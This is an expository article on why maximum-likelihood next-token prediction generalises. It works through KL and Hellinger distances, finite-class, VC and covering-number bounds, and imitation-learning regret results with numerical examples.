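# Why Maximum-Likelihood Next-Token Prediction Generalises: Bounds for General Model Classes and Their Relation to Classical Learning Theory

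## Next-token prediction, maximum likelihood and what a generalisation bound promises

A language model is a probability distribution over pieces of text. Developers train it by adjusting its parameters until it gives high probability to each piece of a large body of writing, given everything before that piece. The model generalises if it also gives high probability to new text from the same source. Statistical learning theory studies when a good fit to a sample carries over to new data. Its central theorems, called generalisation bounds, limit how badly a trained model can do on new data, given the number of training examples and the richness of the set of candidate models. The classical bounds concern yes-or-no rules such as spam filters. Language models need somewhat different bounds, but most of the same tools apply.

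### From text to next-token probabilities

Text enters a model as tokens: words, fragments of words or single characters, all from one finite vocabulary. Cotterell (2026), in *Surprisal Theory is Tautological (without Rational Grounding)*, defines a language model as a probability distribution over all finite strings of tokens, so that the probabilities of all possible strings add up to one. Any such distribution splits into next-token probabilities. For three tokens,

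P(y₁y₂y₃) = P(y₁) × P(y₂ | y₁) × P(y₃ | y₁y₂),

and longer strings follow the same pattern. This factorisation is just the definition of conditional probability applied repeatedly. It assumes nothing about language, and it lets each token depend on everything before it.

Going the other way, from next-token probabilities to a distribution over whole strings, takes some care. If strings can have any length, the model needs a special token that marks the end, and Cotterell points out that an arbitrary collection of next-token probabilities can put some probability on texts that never end. Most of the theory avoids this problem by using n training sequences of exactly H tokens each.

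In a toy language with H = 2, the first token is "good" or "bad" and the second is "news" or "luck". The true source starts with "good" 60% of the time and follows it with "news" 70% of the time. After "bad", both continuations are equally likely. The model gives "good" a probability of 50% and "news" after "good" a probability of 80%, and its probabilities after "bad" are correct.

| Sequence | True probability | Model probability |
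| --- | --- | --- |
| good news | 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42 | 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40 |
| good luck | 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18 | 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10 |
| bad news | 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20 | 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 |
| bad luck | 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20 | 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 |

A model's log loss on a sequence is minus the logarithm of the probability it gives the sequence. For "good news" this is −ln 0.40, or 0.916 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). Because logarithms turn products into sums, this loss is the sum of the losses on the two tokens, −ln 0.5 = 0.693 for "good" and −ln 0.8 = 0.223 for "news". Next-token prediction and whole-sequence prediction therefore have the same objective.

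Training picks one model from a set of candidates called the model class, written Π. For a neural network, Π contains one model for every setting of the weights. Maximum likelihood picks the member of Π that gives the n training sequences the highest probability, or equivalently the lowest total log loss. *The Coverage Principle* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) treats next-token prediction as a case of maximum likelihood over a general class. The theorems concern the model that a perfect optimiser would find. Real training uses stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts the weights in small steps and, as Cotterell notes, is not guaranteed to reach the best member of the class.

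### What low log loss measures

Average the log loss over sequences from the true source P, and the result is the cross-entropy of the model π. Adding and subtracting ln P(y) inside the average gives an identity on which much of the subject rests:

cross-entropy of π = entropy of P + KL(P‖π).

The entropy is the average of −ln P(y), which is the loss the true distribution P would incur as the model. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, KL(P‖π), is the average of ln(P(y)/π(y)) over sequences y drawn from P. In the toy language, the cross-entropy is 1.354 nats, the entropy is 1.317 nats and the KL divergence is 0.037 nats.

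KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions coincide. The textbook *Machine Learning for Inverse Problems and Data Assimilation* (2024) relates this to forecasting, where a scoring rule is strictly proper if the true distribution, and no other, achieves the best expected score. For any such rule, the expected score of a forecast minus that of the truth measures how far apart the two are. Log loss is strictly proper, and for log loss this difference is the KL divergence. This is why predicting tokens well, over enough data, pushes a model towards the whole distribution of text. Cotterell states that, under regularity conditions, the KL divergence of the maximum-likelihood model converges to the smallest that any member of the class achieves as the number of sequences n grows. A generalisation bound is needed to give a figure for a particular n, because the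 limit does not provide one.

Developers can estimate cross-entropy by averaging log loss over held-out text, but they cannot in general estimate KL divergence, as Chen and colleagues stress, because it depends on the unknown probabilities P(y). A measured loss of 1.354 could therefore come from a nearly perfect model of an unpredictable source or from a poor model of a predictable one.

By the chain rule, which follows the factorisation, the KL divergence between two distributions over sequences is the sum of the divergences at each token, each averaged over true contexts. Of the 0.037 nats in the example, 0.020 come from the first token and 0.017 from the second. KL divergence isn't symmetric, so swapping the two distributions gives a different value, 0.033 nats.

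### Two distances that cannot blow up

Bounds also use two other measures of distance, both between 0 and 1. Total variation is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two distributions' probabilities. It equals the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any one event. If the total variation is 0.01, the probability that a text has a given property, such as containing a date, differs between model and source by at most one percentage point. Squared Hellinger distance, written h² here, is half the sum of the squared differences between the square roots of the probabilities. The toy model has a total variation of 0.10 and an h² of 0.0087.

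Three inequalities connect the measures:

- h² ≤ ½ KL
- 2 TV² ≤ KL (Pinsker's inequality)
- h² ≤ TV ≤ h √(2 − h²)

*Machine Learning for Inverse Problems and Data Assimilation* proves the first inequality in a few lines. For any positive x, √x − 1 is at least ½ ln x. Setting x = π(y)/P(y) shows that 1 − √(π(y)/P(y)) is at most ½ ln(P(y)/π(y)). Averaging over sequences drawn from the true distribution P turns the left side into h² and the right side into half the KL divergence. The other two inequalities appear in *An Introductory Guide to Fano's Inequality with Applications in Statistical Estimation* (2019), which omits the factor of one half in the Hellinger distance, so its constants differ.

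By the third line, a small Hellinger distance guarantees a small total variation, though the bound scales with the square root of h². If h² = 0.0001, the total variation is at most about 0.014. Neither distance bounds KL divergence in this way. *f-divergence Inequalities* (2015) notes that two distributions can be arbitrarily close in total variation while their KL divergence is arbitrarily large. For example, if the model gives probability zero to a sentence that the source produces once in a million times, this adds very little to the total variation but makes the KL divergence infinite. A theorem that bounds KL divergence is therefore stronger than one that bounds Hellinger distance, and harder to prove.

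### A small gap and a small distance

Generalisation can mean that a model's training loss is close to its true loss, which is the average loss over fresh data, or that the model is close to the true distribution. A bound that guarantees one may not guarantee the other.

A model that gives every token in a vocabulary of 50,000 the same probability has a loss of ln 50,000, about 10.8 nats per token, on any text. The gap between its training loss and its true loss is therefore exactly zero, but the model is useless. *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) makes the general point that the gap between a classifier's training error and true error does not show whether either error is low. A model that memorises has the opposite problem, a low training loss with a high true loss. If it spreads its probability evenly over a million distinct training documents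 and gives none to any other text, its training loss is 13.8 nats for an entire document, but its true loss is infinite if the source has any chance of producing a document outside the list.

A short argument connects the two promises. Suppose that training loss and true loss differ by at most ε for every model in the class at once. Let π̂ be the maximum-likelihood model and π° the member of the class with the lowest true loss. The true loss of π̂ is at most its training loss plus ε. Its training loss is no higher than that of π°, because training chose π̂. And the training loss of π° is at most its true loss plus ε. Subtract the entropy of the source from both ends of the chain, and what remains is

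KL(P‖π̂) ≤ KL(P‖π°) + 2ε.

The last term bounds the estimation error, which is due to finite data. KL(P‖π°) is the approximation error, the error of the best model in the class, so more data cannot reduce it. A class is well-specified if it contains the true distribution, which makes the approximation error zero, and misspecified otherwise. Learning theory is much more useful for analysing estimation error than approximation error, which depends on what the modeller knows about the domain. Sterkenburg and colleagues observe that the analysis of approximation error stays informal.

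Bounding the generalisation gap over a whole model class is one way to show that the learned model is close to the true distribution. The standard Hellinger-distance guarantee for maximum likelihood does this without bounding the gap.

### The finite-class bound

In the classical setting, an example is an input with a yes-or-no label, such as an email labelled spam or not spam. A rule assigns a label to every input. Its training error is the share of the n training examples it gets wrong, and its true error is the probability of a mistake on a new example. The theory assumes that all examples, old and new, come independently from one unknown distribution.

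For a single rule, fixed in advance, Hoeffding's inequality settles the matter. It is a standard result on averages of independent quantities, and here it gives

probability that the two errors differ by more than ε ≤ 2 exp(−2nε²).

With 10,000 examples and 95% confidence, the gap is at most 0.014.

Training, however, uses the data to choose a rule that does well on them. If 1,024 rules guess independently at random on ten yes-or-no examples, each has a true error of 50%, but the probability that at least one gets all ten right is 63%. Choosing that rule would give a training error of zero.

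The remedy, which Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, works through line by line, is to make the chance of a misleading sample so small for each rule that it stays small for all of them together. The union bound is the fact that the probability of at least one bad event is no more than the sum of their separate probabilities. With |Π| rules in the class, the probability that any of them has a gap above ε is at most 2|Π| exp(−2nε²). Set this equal to δ, the acceptable chance of failure, and solve for ε. With probability at least 1 − δ, every rule in the class has a gap of at most

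√[ (ln(2|Π|) + ln(1/δ)) / 2n ].

For a class of 2¹⁰⁰ rules (about 10³⁰), with 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, ln(2 × 2¹⁰⁰) is 70.0 and ln 20 is 3.0. Their sum divided by 20,000 is 0.00365, whose square root is 0.060. The bound on the gap is therefore six percentage points, compared with 1.4 for a single rule. Squaring the number of rules, to 2²⁰⁰, raises the bound to only 8.4 points.

The bound depends on the logarithm of the class size, which is in effect the number of bits needed to name one member of the class. Zhao reads the bound as a form of Occam's razor: a rule is unlikely to fit the training labels by luck if its description is much shorter than the list of labels. With 10,000 examples, the bound exceeds 1 once naming a rule takes about 29,000 bits. It is then vacuous, because two error rates can never differ by more than 1. A network with only 1,000 weights of 32 bits each takes 32,000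 bits to name, which is enough to make the bound vacuous.

If some rule in the class is perfect and training finds a rule with zero training error, the bound is much tighter. A rule with true error above ε makes no mistakes on n examples with probability at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is below exp(−εn). The union bound then gives a true error of at most (ln |Π| + ln(1/δ))/n, or 0.7% with the same numbers. The rate improves from 1/√n to 1/n because the proof only has to rule out bad rules that happen to make no training errors, rather than estimate every rule's error.

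### Infinite classes: VC dimension and covering numbers

The finite-class bound relies on uniform convergence, which means that training loss and true loss are close for every rule in the class at once. Most useful classes are infinite, and for them the formula above gives infinity. We can instead count the distinct patterns of answers that the rules produce on n given inputs, because rules that give the same answers on those inputs are interchangeable there.

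VC dimension, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, marks where that number stops growing as fast as it could. It is the largest number of inputs on which the class can produce every pattern of yes and no. For example, rules that draw a straight line across a plane and answer "yes" on one side can produce all eight patterns on three points that aren't in a line. No four points can receive all sixteen patterns, so the VC dimension is 3. The number of parameters can be a misleading guide to VC dimension. Zhao gives the example of rules that return the sign of sin(ax), which have one adjustable number, a, but infinite VC dimension, because a fast enough wave can match any pattern on suitably chosen points.

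If the VC dimension k is finite, the Sauer–Shelah lemma limits the number of patterns on n > k inputs to (en/k)ᵏ. For lines in the plane and 10,000 points, that is about 7 × 10¹¹ out of 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ conceivable patterns. An infinite class then behaves much like a finite one. The proof compares training error with the error on an imaginary second sample of the same size, instead of with the true error. The union bound then only has to cover the patterns on the 2n combined inputs. The resulting gap is of order √(k ln(n/k)/n).

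Blumer, Ehrenfeucht, Haussler and Warmuth proved that a class of binary rules is learnable exactly when its VC dimension is finite. Learnable means that, for any chosen accuracy and confidence, some fixed number of examples is enough, whatever the distribution of inputs and whichever rule in the class produced the labels. Uniform convergence shows that a finite dimension is sufficient. To see that it is also necessary, suppose the dimension is infinite. Then for any n there is a set of 2n inputs on which every labelling is possible. Let inputs be drawn uniformly from that set, and let a coin toss set each input's label. After n examples at least half of the inputs remain unseen, and the seen labels carry no information about the labels of the rest, so any algorithm will be wrong about a quarter of the time or more on average.

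This result is strong, but it concerns the worst case over all distributions, so a class of infinite VC dimension may still do well on the data that actually occur. Bounds from VC theory are also often vacuous for modern networks, which can fit even randomly assigned labels.

VC dimension also applies only to yes-or-no answers, and language models output probabilities. For these, the corresponding tool is the covering number, the smallest number of models such that every model in the class lies within a set distance of one of them. Consider the class of biased coins whose probability p of heads lies between 0.1 and 0.9. Moving p by 0.001 within this range changes the log loss on any toss by at most 0.01 nats, so a grid of 400 coins covers the whole class to within 0.01 nats. The finite-class bound applies to this grid if we multiply it by 2.2, because the losses span 2.2 nats whereas errors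 spanned 1. With 10,000 tosses and 95% confidence, it limits the gap between training loss and true loss to 0.048 nats for every coin in the grid. Moving from any coin to its nearest grid point changes each loss by at most 0.01, so the gap for the whole infinite class is at most 0.068 nats. A model with a separate coin for each of d contexts needs at most 400ᵈ grid points. The bound depends on the logarithm of that number, which is about 6d, so for classes like this one the logarithm grows in proportion to the number of parameters.

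### Where language modelling leaves the classical setting

The coin example worked because p stayed away from 0 and 1. If p can go all the way down to 0, the log loss −ln p has no upper limit, so no finite grid is enough and Hoeffding's inequality, which needs a bounded quantity, does not apply. Chen and colleagues illustrate the problem with a coin that rarely lands heads. If the true probability of heads is 0.001, there is a 37% chance that 1,000 tosses produce no heads. Maximum likelihood then sets the probability of heads to zero, which makes the KL divergence infinite even though the estimate is off by only 0.1 percentage points.

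One common fix is to keep every probability above some floor. Cotterell assumes a minimum of η for each token, which caps the loss per token at ln(1/η). *Generalization Bounds for Transformer-Based Next-Token Prediction in a Language Model* (2026) clips the network's raw scores at a level M before turning them into probabilities. Its bound has an estimation term, equal to M/n times the logarithm of a covering number, and a separate term for approximation error. A larger M lets the model express more extreme probabilities but weakens the bound. Hellinger distance needs no such floor because it cannot exceed 1.

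Tokens in a document also depend on one another, whereas classical theory assumes independent examples. Suppose every document in a collection is entirely in English or entirely in French, and a model has to learn what share is French. A hundred documents of 10,000 tokens each contain a million tokens but only a hundred independent observations of the language. If the true share is one half, the typical error is 5 percentage points, compared with 0.05 for a million independent tokens. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) describes the same problem in imitation learning, where a program learns to copy an expert's sequences of actions (the paper counts text generation as a case of it). It reports that the error in predicting the expert's actions does not generally shrink as the sequence length H grows, even with only two candidate models. Longer sequences hold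 more information, but the dependence within each sequence prevents the improvement. The simplest response is to treat a whole sequence as one example and let n count sequences. This keeps the independence assumption, but the bound then doesn't improve with the number of tokens in each sequence.

Finally, the target in next-token prediction is a distribution, whereas in classification each input has a label and a rule is right or wrong about it. The two look similar in some settings. *Information-Theoretic Analysis of Next-Token Prediction under Markovian Data* (2026) points to fine-tuning, where each context comes with a single target token, and to greedy decoding, which always outputs the most likely token. In ordinary text, however, the same context can have many legitimate continuations. In the toy language, the best classifier always answers "news" after "good" and is wrong 30% of the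 time. A model that gives "news" a probability of 0.51 yields the same classifier as the true distribution, which gives it 0.70, so the two have equal error rates. But when text is sampled, "luck" follows "good" 49% of the time under the model and 30% under the true distribution.

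## The basic theorem for any model class, in Hellinger distance

Squared Hellinger distance, which cannot exceed 1, leads to a short theorem. Suppose the class Π is finite and well-specified, and let π̂ be the maximum-likelihood model for n independent training sequences. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ,

h²(P, π̂) ≤ ln(|Π|/δ) / n.

The right-hand side is the same as in the bound for a classification rule with no training errors. That bound required some rule to predict the source perfectly, whereas this theorem holds however random the text is.

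### The proof, line by line

Take one candidate π, fixed before training, and a sequence y from the true source P. The likelihood ratio π(y)/P(y) is above 1 when the candidate gives the sequence more probability than the truth does. The average of its square root is

Σ P(y) √(π(y)/P(y)) = Σ √(P(y) π(y)) = 1 − h²(P, π).

The last step expands the square in the definition of h². Half the sum of (√P − √π)² is ½(ΣP + Σπ − 2Σ√(Pπ)), which equals 1 − Σ√(Pπ) because ΣP and Σπ are both 1. For the toy model of "good news" and "bad luck", h² is 0.0087 and the average, Σ√(Pπ), is 0.99126.

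The ratio for the whole training set is the product of the n separate ratios. Because the sequences are independent, the average of a product is the product of the averages, so the square root of the whole ratio has average

(1 − h²)ⁿ ≤ exp(−n h²).

Markov's inequality turns this average into a bound on a probability. If a quantity is never negative and has average a, it is at least 1 with probability at most a. So the probability that the candidate fits the training data at least as well as the truth is at most exp(−n h²). With 1,000 training sequences, the toy model does so in fewer than one in 6,000 training sets.

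We call a candidate bad if its h² exceeds ε. Each bad candidate has a likelihood at least as high as the true distribution's with probability at most exp(−nε), and there are at most |Π| bad candidates. By the union bound, the probability that at least one of them does is at most |Π| exp(−nε). Setting this bound equal to δ gives ε = ln(|Π|/δ)/n.

The last step of the proof uses the definition of maximum likelihood. Because the true distribution P is in Π, π̂ gives the training data at least as high a likelihood as P does. With probability at least 1 − δ, no bad candidate does this, so π̂ is not bad. Foster and colleagues state the theorem with an extra factor of 2 because their definition of squared Hellinger distance omits the factor of one half.

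The same steps also cover imperfect training. If we apply Markov's inequality at the threshold |Π|/δ instead of 1, we find that with probability at least 1 − δ every π in the class satisfies

h²(P, π) ≤ ln(|Π|/δ)/n + ½ (training loss of π − training loss of P),

where the losses are in nats per sequence. An optimiser that stops within 0.01 nats of the lowest training loss in the class therefore adds at most 0.005 to the bound. This is a strict requirement. For sequences of 1,000 tokens, it means 0.00001 nats per token, and developers do not know the lowest loss that a large network could reach.

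### Why neither length nor the size of the loss enters

A class of networks with one million 8-bit parameters has 2⁸⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ members, and the logarithm of that number is 5.55 million. With 555 million training sequences, the bound on h² is 0.01 at 95% confidence. The probability that a text has any given property then differs between model and source by at most 14 percentage points.

Hoeffding's inequality gives a far worse result for the same class and data. Suppose that each sequence has 1,000 tokens and that no token can cost more than 10 nats, so that the loss on a sequence lies between 0 and 10,000. The finite-class bound on the gap between training loss and true loss is then

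10,000 × √(5.55 million / 1.11 billion) ≈ 700 nats per sequence.

To reach h² ≤ 0.01 by this route, we would have to shrink the gap to 0.01 nats. That takes about 2.8 × 10¹⁸ sequences, five billion times as many as the Hellinger proof needs.

The difference comes from what each proof has to establish. The proof using Hoeffding's inequality has to estimate the loss of every model in the class, including very bad models whose losses vary by thousands of nats between sequences. The Hellinger proof only has to show that bad models have lower likelihood than the true distribution P. If a candidate π gives a training sequence almost no probability, its log loss is enormous, but its likelihood ratio to P is close to zero, which rules the candidate out. A bad candidate could match the likelihood of P only through sequences to which it gives far more probability than P does, and those are rare. Sequences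 for which π(y) is at least t times P(y) have a total probability of at most 1/t under P, because otherwise the candidate's probabilities would add up to more than 1. Foster and colleagues make the same point using the moment generating function of the log loss. The average of exp(−½ × excess loss) always exists and is at most 1, even when the average loss is infinite.

Sequence length does not appear in the bound because the proof never splits a sequence into tokens. The distance h² also refers to whole sequences, so a given value is a stronger guarantee for longer ones. If each sequence consists of H tosses of a fair coin and the model's probability of heads is off by Δ, then h² is about HΔ²/2. A value of 0.01 allows an error of 14 percentage points if H = 1, but only 0.45 points if H = 1,000.

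*Nearly Instance-Optimal Parameter Recovery from Many Trajectories via Hellinger Localization* (2025) builds a general method on this observation. It first uses the Hellinger theorem, with the number of sequences as the sample size, to show that the trained model is near the truth. Close to the truth, h² is a quadratic function of the error in the parameters, and its curvature (the Fisher information) measures how much information a whole sequence carries about them. If every token adds information, the error in the parameters shrinks as though the sample size were n × H. The paper proves rates of this kind for mixtures of Markov chains, two kinds of regression with dependent data and a simplified attention model. The gain depends on how much information the extra tokens add; in the collection of all-English and all-French documents, a longer document carries no further information about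 the share of French.

The drawback of this generality is the term ln|Π|, which is proportional to the total number of bits in the parameters. In the example above, 555 million sequences of 1,000 tokens amount to 555,000 tokens per parameter. A 70-billion-parameter model at the same precision would need 70,000 times as many sequences.

### Infinite classes and the history of the result

For a class with continuous parameters, ln|Π| is infinite, so a covering number replaces it. Foster and colleagues use a cover suited to log loss. A finite set of distributions covers Π at precision ε if every π in Π has a partner π′ in the set with ln(π(y)/π′(y)) ≤ ε for every sequence y. Replacing π with its partner then raises the log loss on any sequence by at most ε, though it may lower the loss by any amount.

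This one-sidedness removes the need for a lower bound on the probabilities. For coins, a partner with probability p′ of heads covers an interval of width e^ε − 1, whatever the value of p′. At a precision of ε = 0.01 nats, 100 coins therefore cover every possible coin, including those that never land heads.

The proof needs three changes. Let π̃ be the partner of the maximum-likelihood model π̂. Its training loss is at most ε above that of π̂, and so at most ε above that of P. The inequality for imperfect training, applied to the N members of the cover, then gives h²(P, π̃) ≤ ln(N/δ)/n + ε/2. The partner is also close to π̂ itself, since their KL divergence is at most ε and h² is at most half of that. Finally, h obeys the triangle inequality, so squaring the sum of the two distances at most doubles the total:

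h²(P, π̂) ≤ 2 ln(N/δ)/n + 2ε.

With 10,000 tosses, a cover of 1,000 coins (ε = 0.001) and 95% confidence, the bound is 0.004 for any coin. The bound from Foster and colleagues has 3 ln(2N/δ) in place of 2 ln(N/δ) because it also covers misspecified classes, for which it adds another error term.

The bound still depends mildly on the sequence length H, through the size of the cover. Small errors at each of H tokens add up, so a cover with precision ε for whole sequences needs precision ε/H for each token. For a model with one coin per context and ε = 0.01, each parameter's contribution to the log of the cover's size grows from ln 100 = 4.6 at H = 1 to ln 100,000 = 11.5 at H = 1,000. Foster and colleagues note that the dependence on H is at most logarithmic for such parametric classes but can be polynomial for richer ones.

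Van der Vaart (2009), in *Entropy Methods in Statistics*, traces the use of entropy, the logarithm of a covering number, to Kolmogorov and Dudley in the 1960s. Le Cam and Birgé applied it to estimators built from statistical tests, and in the 1990s Wong, van de Geer, Birgé and Massart applied it to methods that minimise a loss, which include maximum likelihood. Wong and Shen (1995), in *Probability Inequalities for Likelihood Ratios and Convergence Rates of Sieve MLEs*, proved a general result for infinite classes. They considered all the distributions in a class whose Hellinger distance h from the truth is at least r. They showed that whenever r exceeds a threshold set by the entropy of the class, the largest likelihood ratio among these distributions is exponentially small, with an exponent proportional to nr², with probability exponentially close to 1.

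The best rate in their analysis comes from solving

entropy at distance r = n r².

If the class has d parameters, its entropy is about d ln(1/r), and the solution for r² is about d ln(n)/n. If the entropy grows like 1/r, as it does for some classes of smooth curves, r² shrinks only like n^(−2/3). Shen and Wong (1994), in *Convergence Rate of Sieve Estimates*, found that maximum likelihood can fall short of the best rate when it optimises over the whole of a very large class, but typically reaches it when it optimises over a sieve, a smaller class that grows as data accumulate.

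Foster and colleagues credit the modern form of the theorem to Sara van de Geer's book *Empirical Processes in M-Estimation* (2000) and to Zhang. Zhang's *From ε-entropy to KL-entropy* (2006) replaced the count of models with a KL divergence between the learner's possibly random choice of model and a prior fixed in advance. In the finite case, this amounts to a weighted union bound. Each model gets a weight w(π), with the weights summing to 1, and the learner chooses the model that minimises half the total training loss plus ln(1/w(π)). The term ln|Π| in the theorem then becomes ln(1/w(P)), which is small if the truth has a short description. Zhang applied the analysis to minimum-description-length methods like this one and to Bayesian methods.

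### From distance to performance

A small h² matters in practice only if a model close to the source also behaves like it. Foster and colleagues study whether this holds in imitation learning. A demonstrator acts for H steps and collects a total reward between 0 and R, and the learner sees the actions but not the rewards. The regret is the demonstrator's average reward minus the learner's. For text, each action is a token and the reward might be 1 for a correct answer.

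Earlier theory gave weak guarantees for long sequences. For learners that minimise the share of wrong actions, it gave a regret bound of order R × H × ln|Π|/n. A learner that makes one early mistake can reach a situation the demonstrator never visited and keep failing for the rest of the sequence. With a reward of up to 1 at every step, R equals H, so the number of demonstrations has to grow like H².

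Foster and colleagues showed that log loss removes the factor H if the demonstrator is deterministic. For text, the argument takes only a few lines. Suppose the demonstrator always gives the same answer to a prompt. Every other answer has true probability 0 and contributes ½(0 − √π(y))² = ½π(y) to h². The copy's probability of departing from the demonstrator's answer anywhere in the sequence is therefore at most 2h². Each departure costs at most R, so

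regret ≤ 2R h² ≤ 2R ln(|Π|/δ)/n.

The general theorem, which also covers environments that respond at random, has the constant 8 in place of 2. Errors no longer compound because the proof counts sequences that contain a departure, and the copy and the demonstrator are in identical situations up to the first departure.

The number of demonstrations needed does not depend on H only if the total reward stays within a fixed range as sequences get longer, the class contains the demonstrator, and ln|Π| does not grow with H. The last condition usually means that the model uses the same parameters at every step, as a transformer does. For example, if a demonstrator faces 100 possible situations and chooses among 10 actions in each, ln|Π| is about 230 when one rule covers all steps and about 230,000 when each of 1,000 steps has its own rule.

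| Demonstrator and class | Regret if total reward is at most 1 | Regret if each step can earn 1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Deterministic, shared parameters | ln\|Π\| / n | H ln\|Π\| / n |
| Deterministic, separate rule per step (Π₁ for one step) | H ln\|Π₁\| / n | H² ln\|Π₁\| / n |
| Random, shared parameters, worst case | √(ln\|Π\| / n) | H √(ln\|Π\| / n) |

The table gives the upper bounds of Foster and colleagues, up to constants and logarithmic factors. Random demonstrators are harder to match because the copy can get the proportions wrong. If the demonstrator answers "yes" half the time and the copy does so 60% of the time, h² is only 0.005, but if only "no" is rewarded, the copy is rewarded 40% of the time instead of 50%. Regret then scales with h instead of h², so it shrinks at a rate of 1/√n instead of 1/n.

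How much this matters depends on the variance σ², which measures how much the demonstrator's random choices affect the reward. The main term in the bound is √(12σ²h²). If the demonstrator chooses at random only between equally good wordings, σ² is zero and the bound regains the fast rate, up to a logarithmic factor. Foster and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can avoid an error of order √(σ²/n) in general, even with only two candidate policies.

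Foster and colleagues' lower bounds also apply to interactive learners, which can ask the demonstrator what to do in situations the learner itself has reached. Researchers had previously recommended interaction as the way to avoid the factor H². For well-specified classes with shared parameters, Foster and colleagues found that interaction brings no general improvement over minimising log loss on recorded demonstrations. It can still help when each step has its own rule.

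The theorem casts doubt on the premise of an old worry about language models, that a model has some fixed chance of error at each token. If it did, its chance of completing a long text without error would fall exponentially with length, and critics such as Yann LeCun have suggested that this is a basic limitation of next-token prediction. A bound on h² for whole sequences rules out a fixed error rate per token, because the errors over the whole sequence have to fit within it. Foster and colleagues conclude that the compounding errors seen in practice probably come from whatever makes it hard to get h² small, such as the architecture, the data or the optimiser.

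Their experiments support the theory where its conditions hold. They trained small networks to copy other networks of the same architecture, which made the class well-specified, and scaled rewards so that the total did not grow with length. Regret stayed flat or fell slightly as H increased for a simulated walking figure and the Atari game *BeamRider*. It rose with length on the task closest to language, which was to close a string of brackets in the right order. Longer strings need a more complex demonstrator, so ln|Π| has to grow, and the norms of the demonstrator's weights also grew with H. The rise in regret therefore fits the theorem, but weight norms are only a rough proxy for the size of a class.

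### One long sequence instead of many

The results above all assume n independent sequences. In *A Short Information-Theoretic Analysis of Linear Auto-Regressive Learning*, Ziemann (2024) studies what maximum likelihood achieves with a single sequence whose tokens all depend on one another. Many results for dependent data assume mixing, meaning that distant parts of the sequence are nearly independent. Ziemann sees no reason to believe that natural language has this property and does not assume it.

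The proof still uses the square root of the likelihood ratio, but it replaces the union bound with the mutual information between the trained model and the data, which measures how much the choice of model reveals about the training sequence. Ziemann's theorem bounds the expected h² by twice this mutual information. The mutual information is at most ln|Π| and need not grow with H, even though h² compares distributions over longer sequences as H increases.

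The theorem is weak by itself, since for two equally plausible candidates the bound can be as high as 2 ln 2 = 1.39, and h² never exceeds 1. It becomes useful when combined with some knowledge of how h² grows with length. For a linear model in which each observation is a matrix times the previous one plus Gaussian noise, Ziemann states that the squared error in the matrix, suitably weighted, is at most 20,000 times the mutual information divided by H. However, one step in the derivation bounds a quantity by 10,000 even though it grows with H whenever the learned matrix is wrong, so the stated rate needs a further argument to rule out large errors.

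### When only the correct answers are simple

The theorem is useful only if a class with small ln|Π| contains the true distribution. *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* (Joshi, Li and colleagues, 2025) questions this premise for supervised fine-tuning, in which developers train a model on questions with expert answers. A mathematics problem can have millions of correct solutions that differ in method, wording and punctuation. For Π to contain the expert's distribution over these solutions, we have to model how that expert writes, which may be much harder than describing what makes a solution correct.

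They therefore assume a small class R of possible definitions of correctness, one of which is true, and let the demonstrator choose among correct answers in any way. The goal is to answer correctly as often as the demonstrator does. Maximum likelihood still needs a class of distributions, and the natural choice contains every distribution whose answers are all correct under the same definition in R.

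Their counterexample for this choice uses yes-or-no questions and two definitions of correctness. Under the strict definition only "no" is correct, and under the lenient one both answers are correct. The strict definition is true, so every demonstration says "no". One maximum-likelihood model answers "no" to every question in the training set and "yes" to every other question. It fits the data perfectly, and the lenient definition permits it. If training covers 1,000 questions out of 100,000 equally common ones, this model is right at most 1% of the time. A larger sample does not remove the problem, because the pool of questions can be made larger too.

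The class in this example is infinite, which suggests trying a smaller one with a single model per definition, where each model chooses uniformly among the answers its definition accepts. Joshi and colleagues show that maximum likelihood can fail here too, even with one question and two definitions. One definition accepts 100 answers and the other accepts 101. They share only one answer, which the demonstrator always gives. The first model gives that answer probability 1/100 and the second gives it 1/101, so maximum likelihood picks the first whatever the sample size. If the second definition is the correct one, 99% of the chosen model's answers are wrong.

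The alternative learner of Joshi and colleagues takes a vote among the definitions. Each definition starts with a weight of 1, and for every training question the learner does the following:

1. It gives the answer whose supporting definitions have the largest total weight.
2. It sees the demonstrator's answer and sets the weight of every definition that rejects it to zero.
3. It doubles the weight of every definition that accepts the demonstrator's answer but rejects the learner's own.

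The number of mistakes is bounded even though the learner is never told whether its own answers are correct. The learner chooses the answer with the most support, so the definitions that accept only its answer weigh at least as much as those that accept only the demonstrator's. Step 2 therefore removes at least as much weight as step 3 adds, and the total weight never rises. The true definition is never removed, and its weight doubles at each mistake. After M mistakes its weight is 2ᴹ, which cannot exceed the initial total of |R|, so M is at most log₂|R|. With 2¹⁰⁰⁰ definitions, the learner makes at most 1,000 mistakes on any number of questions. A plain majority vote, which omits the doubling, can make a number of mistakes proportional to |R|.

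The learner keeps the voting rule from each round and answers each new question with one picked at random. Its error rate is of order ln|R|/n if the demonstrator is always right. If the demonstrator is sometimes wrong, a version with gentler weight changes has an error rate that exceeds the demonstrator's by at most order √(ln|R|/n). Syed and Schapire published a related method in 2007, but its guarantee has the slower rate even when the demonstrator is always right. In both counterexamples, the vote immediately settles on the answer that both definitions accept.

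The new learner is not yet a practical replacement for maximum likelihood. A direct implementation stores a weight for every definition, so its running time and memory grow exponentially with the number of parameters. Joshi and colleagues leave a workable version for neural networks as an open problem.

Despite the counterexamples, maximum likelihood achieves the best possible rate when a small Π does contain the demonstrator, as Joshi and colleagues show. A demonstrator who is always right gives wrong answers probability zero, so the model's total probability of a wrong answer is at most 2h², by the same calculation as for deterministic demonstrators. This bound holds however randomly the demonstrator picks among correct answers.

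The counterexamples are fragile. In the yes-or-no case, the model that answers "no" everywhere has the same likelihood as the one that fails, so likelihood alone cannot distinguish them. But a network that shares parameters across questions may well learn the simpler pattern. The example with 100 and 101 answers has no such tie, but it depends on a class that cannot represent a demonstrator with a favourite answer. Adding that one model to the class would remove the failure.

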